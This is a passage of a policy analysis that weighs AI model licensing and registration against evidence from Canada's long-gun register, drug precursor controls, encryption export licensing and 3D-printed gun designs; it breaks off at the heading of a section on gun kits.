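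### Canada's long-gun register

Canada has registered handguns since 1934. In 1995 it passed a law that extended registration to rifles and shotguns ("long guns") and required every gun owner to hold a licence. Owners had until January 2001 to get the licence and until January 2003 to register each gun.

Canada's programme became notorious for its cost, which had reached a net C$946 million by March 2005, according to the Auditor General. That figure includes licensing as well as registration, so it overstates the cost of the register itself. Much of the money went on computers. The first system cost almost C$190 million, more than twice the original estimate, and by 2006 its unfinished replacement was expected to cost at least C$90 million. Running the register was much cheaper than building it. For 2008–09 the government planned to spend C$22.3 million on registration, or about C$3 per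 registered gun.

Canadian officials at first reported that almost 90% of gun owners had complied, but this was the compliance rate for licensing owners, not for registering guns. It also relied on a government estimate from around 2000 that 2.2 or 2.3 million Canadians owned guns. William Baker, who ran the programme, stopped publishing the rate because he could not confirm that estimate. He told a parliamentary committee that nobody knew how many Canadians owned guns (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #5 for Public Safety and National Security*).

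Canada's register held 7.36 million guns in March 2009, including 6.69 million long guns, according to an evaluation by the RCMP (2010), the national police force. A 2017 survey cited in *Effect of firearms legislation on suicide and homicide in Canada* (Langmann, 2020) estimated that Canada had 34.7 guns per 100 people. If the ownership rate was the same in 2009, when the population was just under 34 million, Canadians owned about 11.7 million guns and had registered 63% of them. This is only a rough guide because the survey came eight years later, but the registration rate would still be many times New York's if the estimate were off by a third.

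Canada probably did better because it tied registration to things owners wanted. A Canadian needed a licence to buy ammunition, and could not lawfully buy, sell or inherit a gun without a new registration certificate. Each sale therefore brought another gun onto the register. The US states could not add guns this way because they had banned sales of the guns they were registering. Canada also dropped its registration fees.

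Canada made registering easier by accepting owners' own descriptions of their guns, but this made the register less accurate. Officials planned to check the descriptions when the guns changed hands. When they checked almost 142,000 guns in this way, they had to correct the make of 12% and the serial number of 3%. A wrong serial number can make a gun impossible to trace.

### What the police used it for

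The RCMP counted 9,806 police queries a day in 2009, and defenders of the register often cited this level of use. Most queries were searches for a person's name, and only 271, fewer than 3%, were for a gun's serial number. Many police forces had set their computers to run a name search automatically whenever an officer looked someone up. That search would have shown whether the person held a licence even if Canada had never registered a rifle. The criminologist Gary Mauser, a critic of the register, told Parliament that the count covered the whole firearms database rather than the long-gun register alone, according to openparliament.ca (2010).

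That still leaves about 270 searches a day for specific guns. In an RCMP survey, 81% of trained officers agreed that results from the database had helped them in major operations. Prosecutors also used it. In 2007 the programme prepared 3,606 sworn statements about licences and registrations, three times as many as in 2003.

Of the long guns that police seized from late 2008, 46.5% were on the register, so police could look up a recorded owner for those guns. This is lower than the rough 63% for all guns, as one would expect if people who get into trouble with the police are less likely to register, though neither figure is precise enough to prove it. A register's coverage of misuse (c in the formula above) is likely to be lower than its coverage of guns.

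### Taking guns from people who lose the right to own them

Police can also use a register to see which guns to collect when a court bars someone from having them. Canada checked its licence holders against police reports every day, and in 2007 these checks produced about 97,000 reports for officials to follow up. Officials revoked 1,701 licences that year. The daily check needed only a list of licence holders, but a list of each person's guns should have helped police know when they had collected them all.

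In practice the Canadian authorities often lost track of guns after cancelling their certificates. Between July and October 2005 they cancelled the certificates for 2,653 guns because the owners' licences had expired. The Auditor General found that they did not know what had happened to 62% of those guns, or about 1,650. The programme had no power to seize guns, and the police had no duty to report seizures to it until 2008.

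Illinois also takes guns from people who lose the right to own them, mostly without the help of its new register. The Illinois State Police (2026) carried out just over 1,000 operations to do this in 2025, and Chambana Today reported that they brought nearly 5,000 people into compliance. The operations began in 2019, four years before the state started registering assault weapons, and they target people who have criminal convictions or are under restraining orders. They are evidence for keeping a list of licensed owners, but little evidence either way on whether to list their guns.

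The assault weapon register adds a single "Y" or "N" to an Illinois licence check, showing officers whether the gun owner has declared any banned items, according to the Illinois State Police's *PICA Affidavit Endorsement Added to FOID Status Response* (2023). A "Y" is a useful warning, but so few people have registered that officers can learn almost nothing from an "N". If 20% of licensed owners had a banned gun, as the national poll suggests, then about 19% of those marked "N" at the deadline had one.

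Registration does give the police a simple charge to bring, because possessing an unregistered assault weapon is an offence whatever the person meant to do with it. Lawlor said that Connecticut never aimed for a complete register and mainly wanted fewer of these guns in circulation, which the ban on sales should achieve over time.

### Homicide and suicide in Canada

Canada abolished the long-gun register on 5 April 2012, though a court ordered registration to continue in Quebec. Researchers could therefore look for changes both when the register began and when it ended.

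*Effet de l'assouplissement du contrôle des armes à feu sur les homicides* (Viau-Deschênes, 2018), a master's project at the University of Montreal, examined gun killings in Quebec, Ontario and Alberta using data from 1974 to 2016. Neither the 1995 law nor the later abolition of the long-gun register had a detectable effect on killings with long guns. The 1995 law did have some effect on killings with handguns and prohibited weapons in Quebec and, for a time, in Alberta. The long-gun register is unlikely to have caused that effect, since Canada had already been registering handguns for 60 years and the same law brought in licences and harsher sentences.

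The test was not very sensitive. Quebec kept registering guns after 2012, so only the other two provinces' data reflect the end of registration, and they cover less than five years after it. Canada had 266 gun homicides in 2017. If about a third involved long guns, as the RCMP found in the 2000s, a register that prevented one in ten long-gun homicides would save about ten lives a year nationwide, an effect that would be easy to miss.

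Langmann's peer-reviewed study compared trends in gun deaths with trends in other deaths from 1981 to 2016. It found no reduction in overall homicide or suicide after new gun laws took effect in 1991, 1994 and 2001. Among men aged 60 and over, gun suicides fell but hangings rose, and total suicides hardly changed, so substitution again seems to have cancelled out nearly all of the benefit. The 2001 change was the licence requirement, so the study did not test the register separately. Langmann is a vocal opponent of gun control, as Global News noted when it reported his earlier study, which found a similar result for homicide.

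Canada's long-gun register probably prevented few killings, and possibly none. The rate of homicides with rifles and shotguns fell by 86% between 1975 and 2006, while the handgun rate changed little, according to the Maclean's article *Murders committed with long guns have declined precipitously*. Supporters could cite this decline, but owners had until 2003 to register their long guns, so nearly all of that period came before the register was complete. Earlier controls may explain some of the decline.

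### Millions of owners and a few dozen developers

Registering AI models would be much easier. Canada had to find some two million gun owners, and New York perhaps a million guns, in private homes. Only a few dozen companies develop frontier models, and they announce each one to attract customers. Compliance would not depend on dozens of local sheriffs. Officials could compile most of the list from press releases, so they would know the total and easily notice a missing entry. Gun owners stayed silent mainly because nobody would find out, which hardly applies to a company with a product to sell.

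Near-complete registration of developers is therefore realistic, but Canada's experience suggests it might not reduce misuse much. Canada registered well over half its guns and recorded who held each one, but researchers could not detect a drop in killings. A register of AI developers would not even name the people who use the models.

A government could also try to register the people who use AI models. Companies that host models already have customer accounts. For open-weight models, the government would have to ask everyone with a downloaded copy to come forward. Much like New York's rifle owners, these people are numerous, appear on no complete list, and would gain almost nothing by registering.

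## Controls on the chemicals used to make drugs

Gun permits and registers apply to the people who buy or own weapons, but most AI proposals would apply to suppliers. Controls on drug chemicals provide evidence about both approaches, because they cover suppliers and buyers. Making methamphetamine, heroin or cocaine requires chemicals, most of which also have lawful uses, for example in cold medicine and plastics. Drug agencies call these chemicals precursors, a term that here includes "essential chemicals", which help to produce a drug but, unlike precursors in the strict sense, don't become part of it. Since 1989, governments in North America, Europe and Australia have introduced controls on precursors. Some controls require chemical companies to keep records, register or hold a licence, and others limit how much cold medicine a customer can buy.

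These controls are meant to make the drug more expensive. According to Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, a drug maker who finds the usual chemical hard to buy can stop making the drug, smuggle or steal the chemical, or switch to a chemical or method that the law does not cover. Until a replacement works well, less of the drug reaches the market, its price rises and people use less of it.

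### A review of 37 controls

*Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) is the widest survey of the evidence. It includes 26 studies, selected from 11,289 search results. To be included, a study needed either a comparison group or at least three measurements before a chemical control began and three after.

Almost all of the 26 studies use interrupted time series. The researcher models the trend and seasonal pattern in a monthly figure, such as hospital admissions, and looks for a sudden change when the control starts. The reviewers rated most of the studies at low risk of bias, but they saw a high risk that outside events had affected the results in seven of them.

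The studies cover 37 interventions, 14 of which were effective. Five of the ten controls on wholesale trade worked, compared with seven of the 25 on retail sales. The other two interventions were police actions that shut down a company diverting chemicals to drug makers, and both worked.

The failures had three main causes. Some rules covered chemicals that drug makers hardly used. Others targeted people cooking small batches at home, although large producers supplied most of the drug. In other cases the makers, or their competitors abroad, found another source of the chemicals.

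These totals are a poor guide to how likely a new control is to succeed. A 2005 US rule on mixtures containing a chemical used to make heroin counts as a failure because nothing changed afterwards. But heroin makers were using the pure chemical at the time, so the rule may have prevented them from switching to mixtures later. Oregon's 2006 decision to require a prescription for certain cold medicines also counts as a failure, but by then the state had few drug laboratories left to close.

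The evidence is also narrow. Of the 26 studies, 20 are from the United States, 23 concern methamphetamine, and 12 come from a single team led by James Cunningham. None of the 26 examines fentanyl or measures how strictly officials enforced the rules.

### US laws on wholesalers

The first US law on the trade in chemicals used to make drugs took effect in 1989. Importers, exporters, manufacturers and distributors had to keep records of sales of the listed chemicals and report suspicious orders. They also had to give at least 15 days' notice of large imports or exports, and officials could suspend a shipment or disqualify a customer. The power to suspend shipments made the notice requirement work much like a licence.

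Later laws controlled more chemicals and made distributors register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The table gives some of the larger effects that Giommoni and colleagues report for these laws.

| In force from | Drug | Effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Methamphetamine | California hospital admissions down 35% | Up to 3 years |
| 1989 | Heroin | US price up 93%, purity down 40% | 2 to 5 years |
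| 1989 | Cocaine | US price up 36%, purity down 4% | 1 to 2 years |
| 1995 | Methamphetamine | California hospital admissions down 48% | Rising again after 6 months |
| 1997 | Methamphetamine | California hospital admissions down 53% | Rising again after 1 year |
| 2006 | Cocaine | US price up 100%, past-year use down 32% | At least 7 years |

Lawmakers had to keep expanding the methamphetamine laws because each one left a gap. The 1989 law covered the main ingredients, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, as bulk powder but not as tablets, so methamphetamine makers bought tablets. The next law restricted ephedrine tablets but not those that combined ephedrine with another medicine. A third law tightened the rules on both combination products and pseudoephedrine but exempted blister packs. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) conclude in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* that each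 law pushed makers towards whatever was still unregulated.

That third law came into force in two stages, which makes it a useful test of targeting. In October 1996 it began to cover combination products containing ephedrine, which large producers did not use much, and hospital admissions, arrests, price and purity did not change. In October 1997 it began to cover pseudoephedrine products, and methamphetamine arrests in California fell by 60%. The country, the drug and the law were the same, so the choice of chemical probably explains most of the difference.

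The market recovered sooner in the US Southwest, probably because precursors were easier to get from Mexico. In Texas, the 1997 stage had no detectable effect on treatment admissions, perhaps because Mexican methamphetamine kept arriving, though Texas also had few patients.

Canada went furthest towards formal licensing. It required licences to make, package or distribute ephedrine and pseudoephedrine from January 2003, and added identity checks on customers later that year. Hospital admissions linked to methamphetamine rose by about 20% after the identity checks, and again after Canada extended the controls to solvents and acids in 2004. The purity of methamphetamine in the United States rose after the licensing requirement and the identity checks, and fell after the 2004 extension.

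The researchers suggested that larger, more skilled groups had replaced small producers. Giommoni doubts this because other research found that the number of sellers, importers and exporters in Canada was growing. The Canadian results do not support the idea that a formal licence works better than records and registration, though they are not enough to conclude that licensing made things worse.

### Shutting down one supplier in 1995

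The largest disruption came when US authorities closed a company that had been diverting chemicals to methamphetamine makers. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to the drug halved, admissions for treatment fell by 35%, and use among people under arrest fell by 55%.

Prices returned to normal within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly recovered within 18 months. If hospital admissions fell by half at once and then rose steadily back to normal over those 18 months, the closure prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. That is a substantial benefit from one enforcement action, although it did not change the long-term trend.

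The review almost certainly counts the same fall twice, crediting it once to the company's closure and once to the 1995 law. The closure came in mid-1995, and the law took effect that August. Cunningham's team credited the law with a 48% fall in California hospital admissions and a 51% fall in arrests. Dobkin and Nicosia credited the closure with a 50% fall in each.

If the law caused the collapse, then duties on a whole industry can disrupt a drug market. If the closure caused it, the authorities mainly needed to find the worst supplier, and the law's registration and record-keeping rules were useful only as far as they helped with that. The speed of the collapse fits the closure better, because a duty to register and keep records would normally take time to change what companies sell.

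Dobkin and Nicosia, quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, attributed the effect to "a highly concentrated input supply market". Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine come from large industrial plants, and few companies can make them. A kitchen or garage laboratory can turn them into methamphetamine but can't easily make them itself.

### Mexico's import limits and the closure of 2007

By the mid-2000s, Mexico was the main source of methamphetamine in the United States. In November 2005 the Mexican government cut imports of pseudoephedrine to the amount that lawful manufacturers needed. Treatment admissions for methamphetamine then fell by 12% in Mexico and 11% in Texas. These effects lasted about a year, and methamphetamine use across the United States did not change.

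A much larger fall followed in March 2007, when Mexico closed Unimed Pharm Chem de México. The authorities accused the company of importing pseudoephedrine with forged permits and seized more than US$200 million in cash. Treatment admissions fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas. In US surveys, the number of people who had used methamphetamine in the past year fell by 35%.

Mexico banned almost all use of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in 2008. The ban had no detectable effect in the United States and coincided with a 15% fall in treatment admissions in Mexico. One would normally expect a ban to do more than the closure of one company, but most of the diverted supply may already have gone. If the accusation about forged permits is correct, Mexico's permit system did not stop one of its largest offenders before the police intervened.

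The fall in US methamphetamine use after the closure appears to have lasted until at least 2014, despite a partial recovery. This is surprising, because most disruptions to methamphetamine lasted two years or less. The fall also came within months of a similar fall in cocaine use, described below, so one cause may have affected both drugs. But heroin and marijuana use did not fall, which is evidence against a general decline in drug use.

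Drug makers found a substitute, though at first it was worse. Methamphetamine comes in two mirror-image forms, one much stronger than the other. Pseudoephedrine yields mainly the strong form, while another precursor, P2P, yields an equal mixture that takes more work to purify. *Mexico's precursor chemical controls* (Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues, 2013) tested whether Mexico's rules had pushed the US market towards the weaker types. According to Giommoni's summary, the strong form became less common in US drug samples and weaker types became more common. The controls may therefore have reduced the harm from each dose as well as the number of doses.

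### The 2006 rule on a cocaine chemical

A US rule of December 2006 covered sodium permanganate, which cocaine makers could use in place of a chemical that the United States had controlled since 1989. Distributors had to register with the DEA and record all but small sales, and the DEA could revoke the registration of any distributor that endangered the public. The registration was therefore a licence, if the test is whether the authority can withdraw permission.

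According to the studies, cocaine's price doubled, its purity fell by 35% and the number of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32%, with little or no recovery in the following five to eight years. US production and exports of the chemical had surged just before the rule, which suggests that drug makers were buying it. Mexico's closure of Unimed cut methamphetamine use by about as much for about as long, but that effect had partly worn off by 2013.

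Giommoni nevertheless gives two reasons to doubt that the rule alone caused the change. Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from a Colombian coca field to an American street, yet the market appeared to change almost as soon as the rule took effect. Cunningham's team argued that cocaine makers kept no stocks of the chemical, so a shortage would affect them immediately. But the immediate fall in production that might follow would not explain why cocaine already on its way to New York should become scarce.

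The other doubt is that a change in Colombia's anti-drug strategy could have reduced the supply of cocaine to the United States even without the chemical rule. In 2006, under a new defence minister, the Colombian government began putting less effort into destroying coca crops and more into intercepting cocaine and closing laboratories. Between 2006 and 2009, Colombian cocaine seizures rose by 60% and laboratory closures by 26%.

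The timing of the fall in supply could help separate the two explanations. Colombian police raids intensified over several years, so they should have reduced supply gradually, whereas a sudden chemical shortage should have reduced it sharply after the shipping delay. Data from outside the United States would also help. As Giommoni and colleagues point out, the whole world gets its cocaine from South America, so a rule that disrupted production there should have caused shortages in other countries too. Researchers have yet to show whether it did.

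The 2006 rule may have had one of the most lasting effects in this literature, though whether it worked is less certain than for most of the other successes. The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the 1995 collapse in the methamphetamine market, which two research teams both found.

### Limits on cold medicine

After the wholesale laws, many US methamphetamine makers bought pseudoephedrine from pharmacies as cold medicine. The DEA counted almost 24,000 methamphetamine laboratory incidents in 2004, including discoveries of dumped waste and equipment, according to Mexico News Daily's *Methamphetamine is new drug of choice in Mexico's domestic market*. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much of these medicines a customer could buy and made shops keep them out of customers' reach. Most also required buyers to show identification, and 24 required a logbook of sales. A federal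 law extended similar rules to every state in 2006.

Because states passed their laws at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare the change in each state after its law with the change over the same months in states that had not yet passed one. The comparison mattered because the number of laboratories was already falling across the country before most of the laws began. By 2007 the police were finding less than half as many as before 2004.

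The laws reduced the number of laboratories by 36%. The true effect may be slightly larger, because some police forces used the logbooks to visit people who repeatedly bought cold medicine, which could have made the remaining laboratories more likely to be found. If a law halved the number of laboratories but made each one 10% more likely to be found, the number of discoveries would fall by only 45%.

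Small laboratories accounted for most of the decline. The number able to make between two and eight ounces at a time fell by 54%. The number in the largest size category fell by 22%, but that result was not statistically significant. Dobkin and colleagues estimated that the laws cut overall production capacity within a state by 26%.

They found no sign that any of this made the drug harder to get. The average price was $49 a gram before the laws, and their estimates of the change ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89. Purity, if anything, rose. Positive drug tests at workplaces and in hospitals did not fall, and neither did arrests for possession or sale.

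Part of the explanation is that the controls covered only some of the supply. The DEA estimated that 53% of the US supply in 2004 came across the south-western border, which left at most 47% for American laboratories. Cutting that 47% by about a quarter would remove only about 12% of the total supply, even if nobody replaced the lost production.

Other retail controls had similarly weak effects on drug use. In 2001 the United States cut the amount of pseudoephedrine a customer could buy at once from 24 grams to 9. In *Are methamphetamine precursor control laws effective tools to fight the methamphetamine epidemic?*, Nonnemaker, Engelen and Shive (2011) studied federal and Californian limits from this period. They found some reduction in domestic production, but also evidence that methamphetamine prices fell, purity rose and more people entered treatment.

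When Mississippi made the medicines available only on prescription in 2010, the number of laboratories the police seized fell by at least half, but the price of methamphetamine did not change.

A register of buyers had no clearer results in Queensland, Australia, where pharmacies recorded pseudoephedrine sales in a shared electronic system from 2005. The police found more laboratories once 90% of pharmacies had joined, but the figures can't show whether the system helped the police find them or there were more to find. Arrests for supplying the drug increased, but arrests for producing it did not change significantly.

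### Imports from Mexico

Imports from Mexico replaced the American production lost after the cold-medicine laws. Freylejer and Orr (2023) estimated the extent of this shift in *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets*. According to Giommoni and colleagues' summary, the laws raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114% to 190%. The share of the drug that came from Mexico rose from about 60% to between 75% and 85% near the border, and from 40% to between 60% and 75% in the areas farthest from it.

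This switch offset 62% to 83% of the price increase that the laws would otherwise have caused. For example, if the laws would have raised the American price of methamphetamine by $50 a gram without imports, they would have raised it by $8.50 to $19 with imports.

Even that is more than the largest rise Dobkin and colleagues estimated, which was $2.89. Their price data came from purchases by law enforcement officers and are patchy, so they could have missed a modest increase. Alternatively, imports may have offset nearly all of the effect. Either way, the rate of substitution (s in the formula) was high enough to undo most of the benefit of closing the laboratories.

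The Czech Republic had the same problem on a smaller scale when it restricted sales of cold medicine in 2009. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) found no fall in methamphetamine arrests or non-fatal poisonings. Producers could get the medicine from neighbouring countries with weaker rules, and organised groups, including foreign ones, became more involved in the trade.

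### Side effects

*Breaking the Crystal Methamphetamine Economy* (d'Este, 2021) found that property and violent crime rose by about 3% to 4% for up to seven months after the US cold-medicine laws took effect. The evidence was stronger in counties where laboratories had been operating. One possible reason is that people who used to make the drug, for themselves or for sale, now needed money to buy it. The rise in crime partly offset the benefits of closing the laboratories.

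The controls had benefits even though drug use did not fall. Home laboratories produce toxic waste and can catch fire, so having fewer of them protects the people who live nearby. The move to Mexican methamphetamine, which is usually smoked, also seems to have changed how people took the drug. After the US laws of the 1990s, injecting became less common in California, while smoking, which is less dangerous, rose by 40% at one point.

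The cold-medicine laws also inconvenienced millions of customers who only wanted to treat a blocked nose. Giommoni notes that the cost to lawful industry still needs study. It could be significant, because most of these chemicals have many ordinary uses.

### Methamphetamine today

Methamphetamine in the United States is now purer than it was before the 1995 closure. The DEA's *CY 2023 Annual Methamphetamine Report* gives an average purity of 94.9% for the crystalline form. The agency's chemists analysed 706 samples in more detail and traced 98.4% of them to P2P rather than the ingredients in cold medicine. The samples also contained almost none of the weaker form of the drug, so producers have solved the problem that made P2P a poor substitute in the 2000s. The DEA warns that these samples do not represent the whole market, but the results are so one-sided that this matters little.

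*Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), reports that authorities worldwide seized three times as much methamphetamine in 2024 as in 2014, while the amount of precursor chemicals they intercepted fell by 85%. Seizures depend on police effort as well as supply, but if controls were making the chemicals scarce, methamphetamine seizures would probably not have risen so much.

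Producers have also switched back and forth between chemicals. UNODC found that they increasingly used P2P and related chemicals from 2014 to 2021. Some of these then came under international control, and after 2022 traffickers in some countries seem to have returned to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. Those two chemicals made up about two thirds of the precursors seized in 2024, though producers in North America and Europe still rely mainly on P2P.

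Some suppliers now design new chemicals that the law doesn't cover. These "designer precursors" often have no lawful use, and drug makers can readily convert them into controlled precursors. To ban them, the authorities have to list each one by name or describe a whole family, and they can do neither until they know what to look for.

### Fentanyl and Chinese export permits

The latest evidence that a precursor shortage can save lives comes from fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. US deaths from synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold in 15 years to a peak of 76,000 in 2023. By the end of 2024 the annual rate had fallen by over a third. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) examined whether a fall in supply could explain the decline.

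Several pieces of evidence suggest that Chinese restrictions on the chemicals used to make fentanyl may have reduced overdose deaths. Mentions of fentanyl shortages jumped in mid-2023, just as deaths began to fall in the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that deaths also fell in Canada around the same time, even though Canada has handled addiction very differently. Canadian criminals also get their chemicals from China, so Chinese action against suppliers could explain both declines. *Study: Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths* (Driscoll, 2026), a University of Maryland summary of the research, calls restrictions on precursors in China the most likely cause.

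This is weaker evidence than a before-and-after study of one law, because the possible cause is inferred from a fall in deaths. But if the explanation is right, precursor controls prevented tens of thousands of deaths. The decline has also lasted longer than experts expected, even though producers can still use other chemicals and methods.

China's best-known controls came too late to have started the decline in deaths, so if Chinese action did start it, that action came earlier. Deaths had been falling for more than two years when China began, in November 2025, to require permits to export 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico. It added three chemicals in May 2026 and two in September, according to Associated Press' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

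The permits also have an obvious gap. They apply to exports of 18 chemicals to the United States, Mexico and Canada. According to Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026), a separate list covers exports to Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan, and listed chemicals can go anywhere else without a permit. An exporter could therefore sell to a buyer in another country, who could send the chemicals on to Mexico.

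Trade data suggest that the supply chain already makes such changes. *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026), from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, found that total precursor shipments to Mexico have stayed broadly stable since 2020, while the routes, companies, intermediary countries and types of chemical have all changed. But the institute's *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026), published four months earlier, linked tighter Mexican monitoring to a drop in observed shipments, though it warned that traffickers could use false labels or other routes.

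A stable total makes a fentanyl shortage harder to confirm but does not rule it out, since the total could hide a fall in the few chemicals that fentanyl makers need most.

Sellers who lose one outlet can also find another. *The Storefront Loophole* (Latham, 2026), written for the research group C4ADS, found that three online marketplaces registered in the United States were still carrying advertisements from five Chinese chemical companies that the US government had already acted against, with measures including sanctions, criminal charges and website seizures.

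### Few suppliers and no close substitute

The number of suppliers mainly affected how much a control disrupted the market. In 1995 and 2007, the authorities cut off a large part of the supply by closing one company each time. The cold-medicine laws were aimed at thousands of pharmacies and home laboratories, and the laboratories together made less than half of the drug.

How long the effect lasted depended more on how good the next best source or chemical was. The 1995 closure hit a highly concentrated market, yet prices recovered in four months because methamphetamine makers could get their ingredients in another form. Giommoni and colleagues think heroin and cocaine took longer to recover because their makers have fewer chemicals to choose from and can't easily move production away from where the crops grow.

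The cocaine controls come closest to a direct comparison. The 1989 law controlled one chemical but left a near-identical one available, and its effect on cocaine lasted one to two years. The 2006 rule covered both chemicals, and its effect lasted at least seven years. If the doubts about the 2006 rule are right, though, this comparison is much weaker.

A substitute can also improve with time. Mexican producers made a weaker drug from P2P in the 2000s, but an almost pure one by 2023. A study that ended in 2010 would have found that the controls had made methamphetamine less potent, but that is no longer true.

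Frontier AI, like the ephedrine trade, has few suppliers, so licensing could affect most of the supply of the most capable models at once. But drug makers needed months or years to find new chemicals and learn to use them, whereas someone who loses access to a hosted model can switch as soon as a comparable open-weight model is available.

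## Encryption software, printable guns and gun kits

Computer files, unlike drug chemicals, never run out. The US government has twice tried to license the publication of files it considered dangerous, first encryption software in the 1990s and then designs for printable guns from 2013. In 2022 it began to require a licence to sell kits for making guns at home. The kits are a useful comparison because, like the printable designs, they let people avoid a licensed gun shop, but somebody has to manufacture and ship each one.

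### The export licence for encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government kept strong encryption on its list of munitions, alongside bombs and flamethrowers. Americans could use it freely at home but needed the State Department's approval to export it, according to *Bernstein v. United States*, an encyclopedia article on the main court case. Courts almost never reviewed officials' decisions, according to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999). The government's main aim was to let US intelligence agencies keep reading foreign communications.

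The licence had its largest effect on mass-market products such as web browsers. Officials readily approved exports with keys of up to 40 bits, meaning strings of 40 ones and zeros. This allowed about 1.1 trillion possible keys, which was already too few to be secure. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the export version of Netscape, then the leading browser, by trying keys for about eight days, mostly on ordinary workstations. Netscape's American version used 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the same computers could not have found a 128-bit key in the lifetime of the universe.

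For most of the decade, foreigners who used American software with its standard settings had encryption that a government could break. They presumably included some criminals and spies, though nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how much the agencies learned from them. They also included many online shoppers, whose card numbers were easier to steal as a result. In 2015, after the rule had ended, researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys.

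People who wanted strong encryption could get it anyway. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email. Copies appeared on the internet and soon reached other countries. Federal investigators examined for about three years whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. By then people worldwide were using PGP, and a conviction would not have removed it from their computers. The export rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published the source code of a later version on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

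The share of people who found a substitute (s in the formula) was therefore close to 1 among those willing to install PGP and low among the millions who never thought about encryption. Licensing was meant to hinder foreign governments and serious criminals, but it mostly affected other people.

### Bernstein and the rules of 2000

The licence requirement also applied to academic work. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish the code and discuss it at conferences. The rules required him to submit his ideas for review, register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence to publish, according to *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, a case summary from the digital rights group EFF. Bernstein sued, arguing that this violated his constitutional right to free speech.

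A district court agreed with Bernstein in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licence requirement unlawfully restrained it. That December, President Clinton moved the licensing of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and Bernstein continued his case against the new rules. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges also sided with him. They treated the export rules as a licensing system for publication, and objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and included too few procedural safeguards.

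This ruling has a reputation for having settled that the government can't license software. It did not. The same court withdrew the opinion within months so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before that happened. The judges' reasoning also left room for a narrower licence, with clear criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. (A later section takes up what free-speech law might mean for AI licences.)

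In January 2000 the Commerce Department began to let companies export most encryption products, with keys of any length, after a single technical review. Developers who posted free source code online no longer needed a licence and only had to send officials a copy or the web address. The lawsuits probably contributed to the change, but so did commercial pressure, because foreign companies were selling their own strong encryption and online shopping depended on it.

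### Files for printable guns

The State Department used the same arms-export rules again in 2013. On 5 May, Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, published design files for the Liberator, a pistol made almost entirely of 3D-printed plastic. Three days later the department demanded that the group take down those files and the files for nine other printable gun components, according to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*. Officials reasoned that putting the designs on a public website was a way of exporting technical data about a weapon. They had not yet decided whether the files needed a licence, but told Wilson to treat the files as controlled until they made a decision.

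Wilson complied the same day. People had already downloaded the Liberator files more than 100,000 times, many of them from Mega, a file-hosting service in New Zealand, according to Popular Science (2013). It also reported that the file-sharing site Pirate Bay had copies. Wilson told Forbes that removing the data from public access "might be an impossible standard", Smithsonian Magazine reported. The government found the publisher and got his full cooperation within days, but this made almost no difference to whether people could get the files.

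Defense Distributed sued, and a 2018 settlement with the Justice Department allowed it to publish the designs. A federal judge declared the settlement illegal the following year, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). The Commerce Department later took over these controls too, and it still requires a licence to post ready-to-print gun designs online. Copies of the designs stayed available elsewhere throughout.

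For years, however, the files led to little crime. In November 2021, more than eight years after the Liberator, police and federal agents searched the basement of a convicted felon in Wisconsin. They found several 3D printers, memory cards with gun designs, and a working plastic pistol that an airport metal detector could not pick up. This was the first documented seizure of such a gun, according to *Privately Made Firearms*, a report by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces US gun law.

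Someone with the files still had to make the gun, and early printed guns were slow to make and unreliable. Criminals also had easier ways to get a weapon, including the kits described below. Both obstacles have since weakened, and ATF reports that police increasingly come across printed guns. If the danger lay mainly in what printers would later be able to do, governments had to control the files before anyone could show they were dangerous, because by the time there was evidence it was too late to withdraw them.

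Some officials now want to control the printers. In 2025 Manhattan's district attorney asked a Chinese manufacturer to install software that would refuse to print common gun parts. New York's governor proposed in January 2026 to require such software on every 3D printer sold in the state (Kriegstein, 2026, *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak*). Unlike the files, printers come from companies whose sales a state can block. But the proposal would not affect printers people already own, and the software would have to recognise gun parts even when someone had altered their shape.

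### Gun kits and the people who bought them

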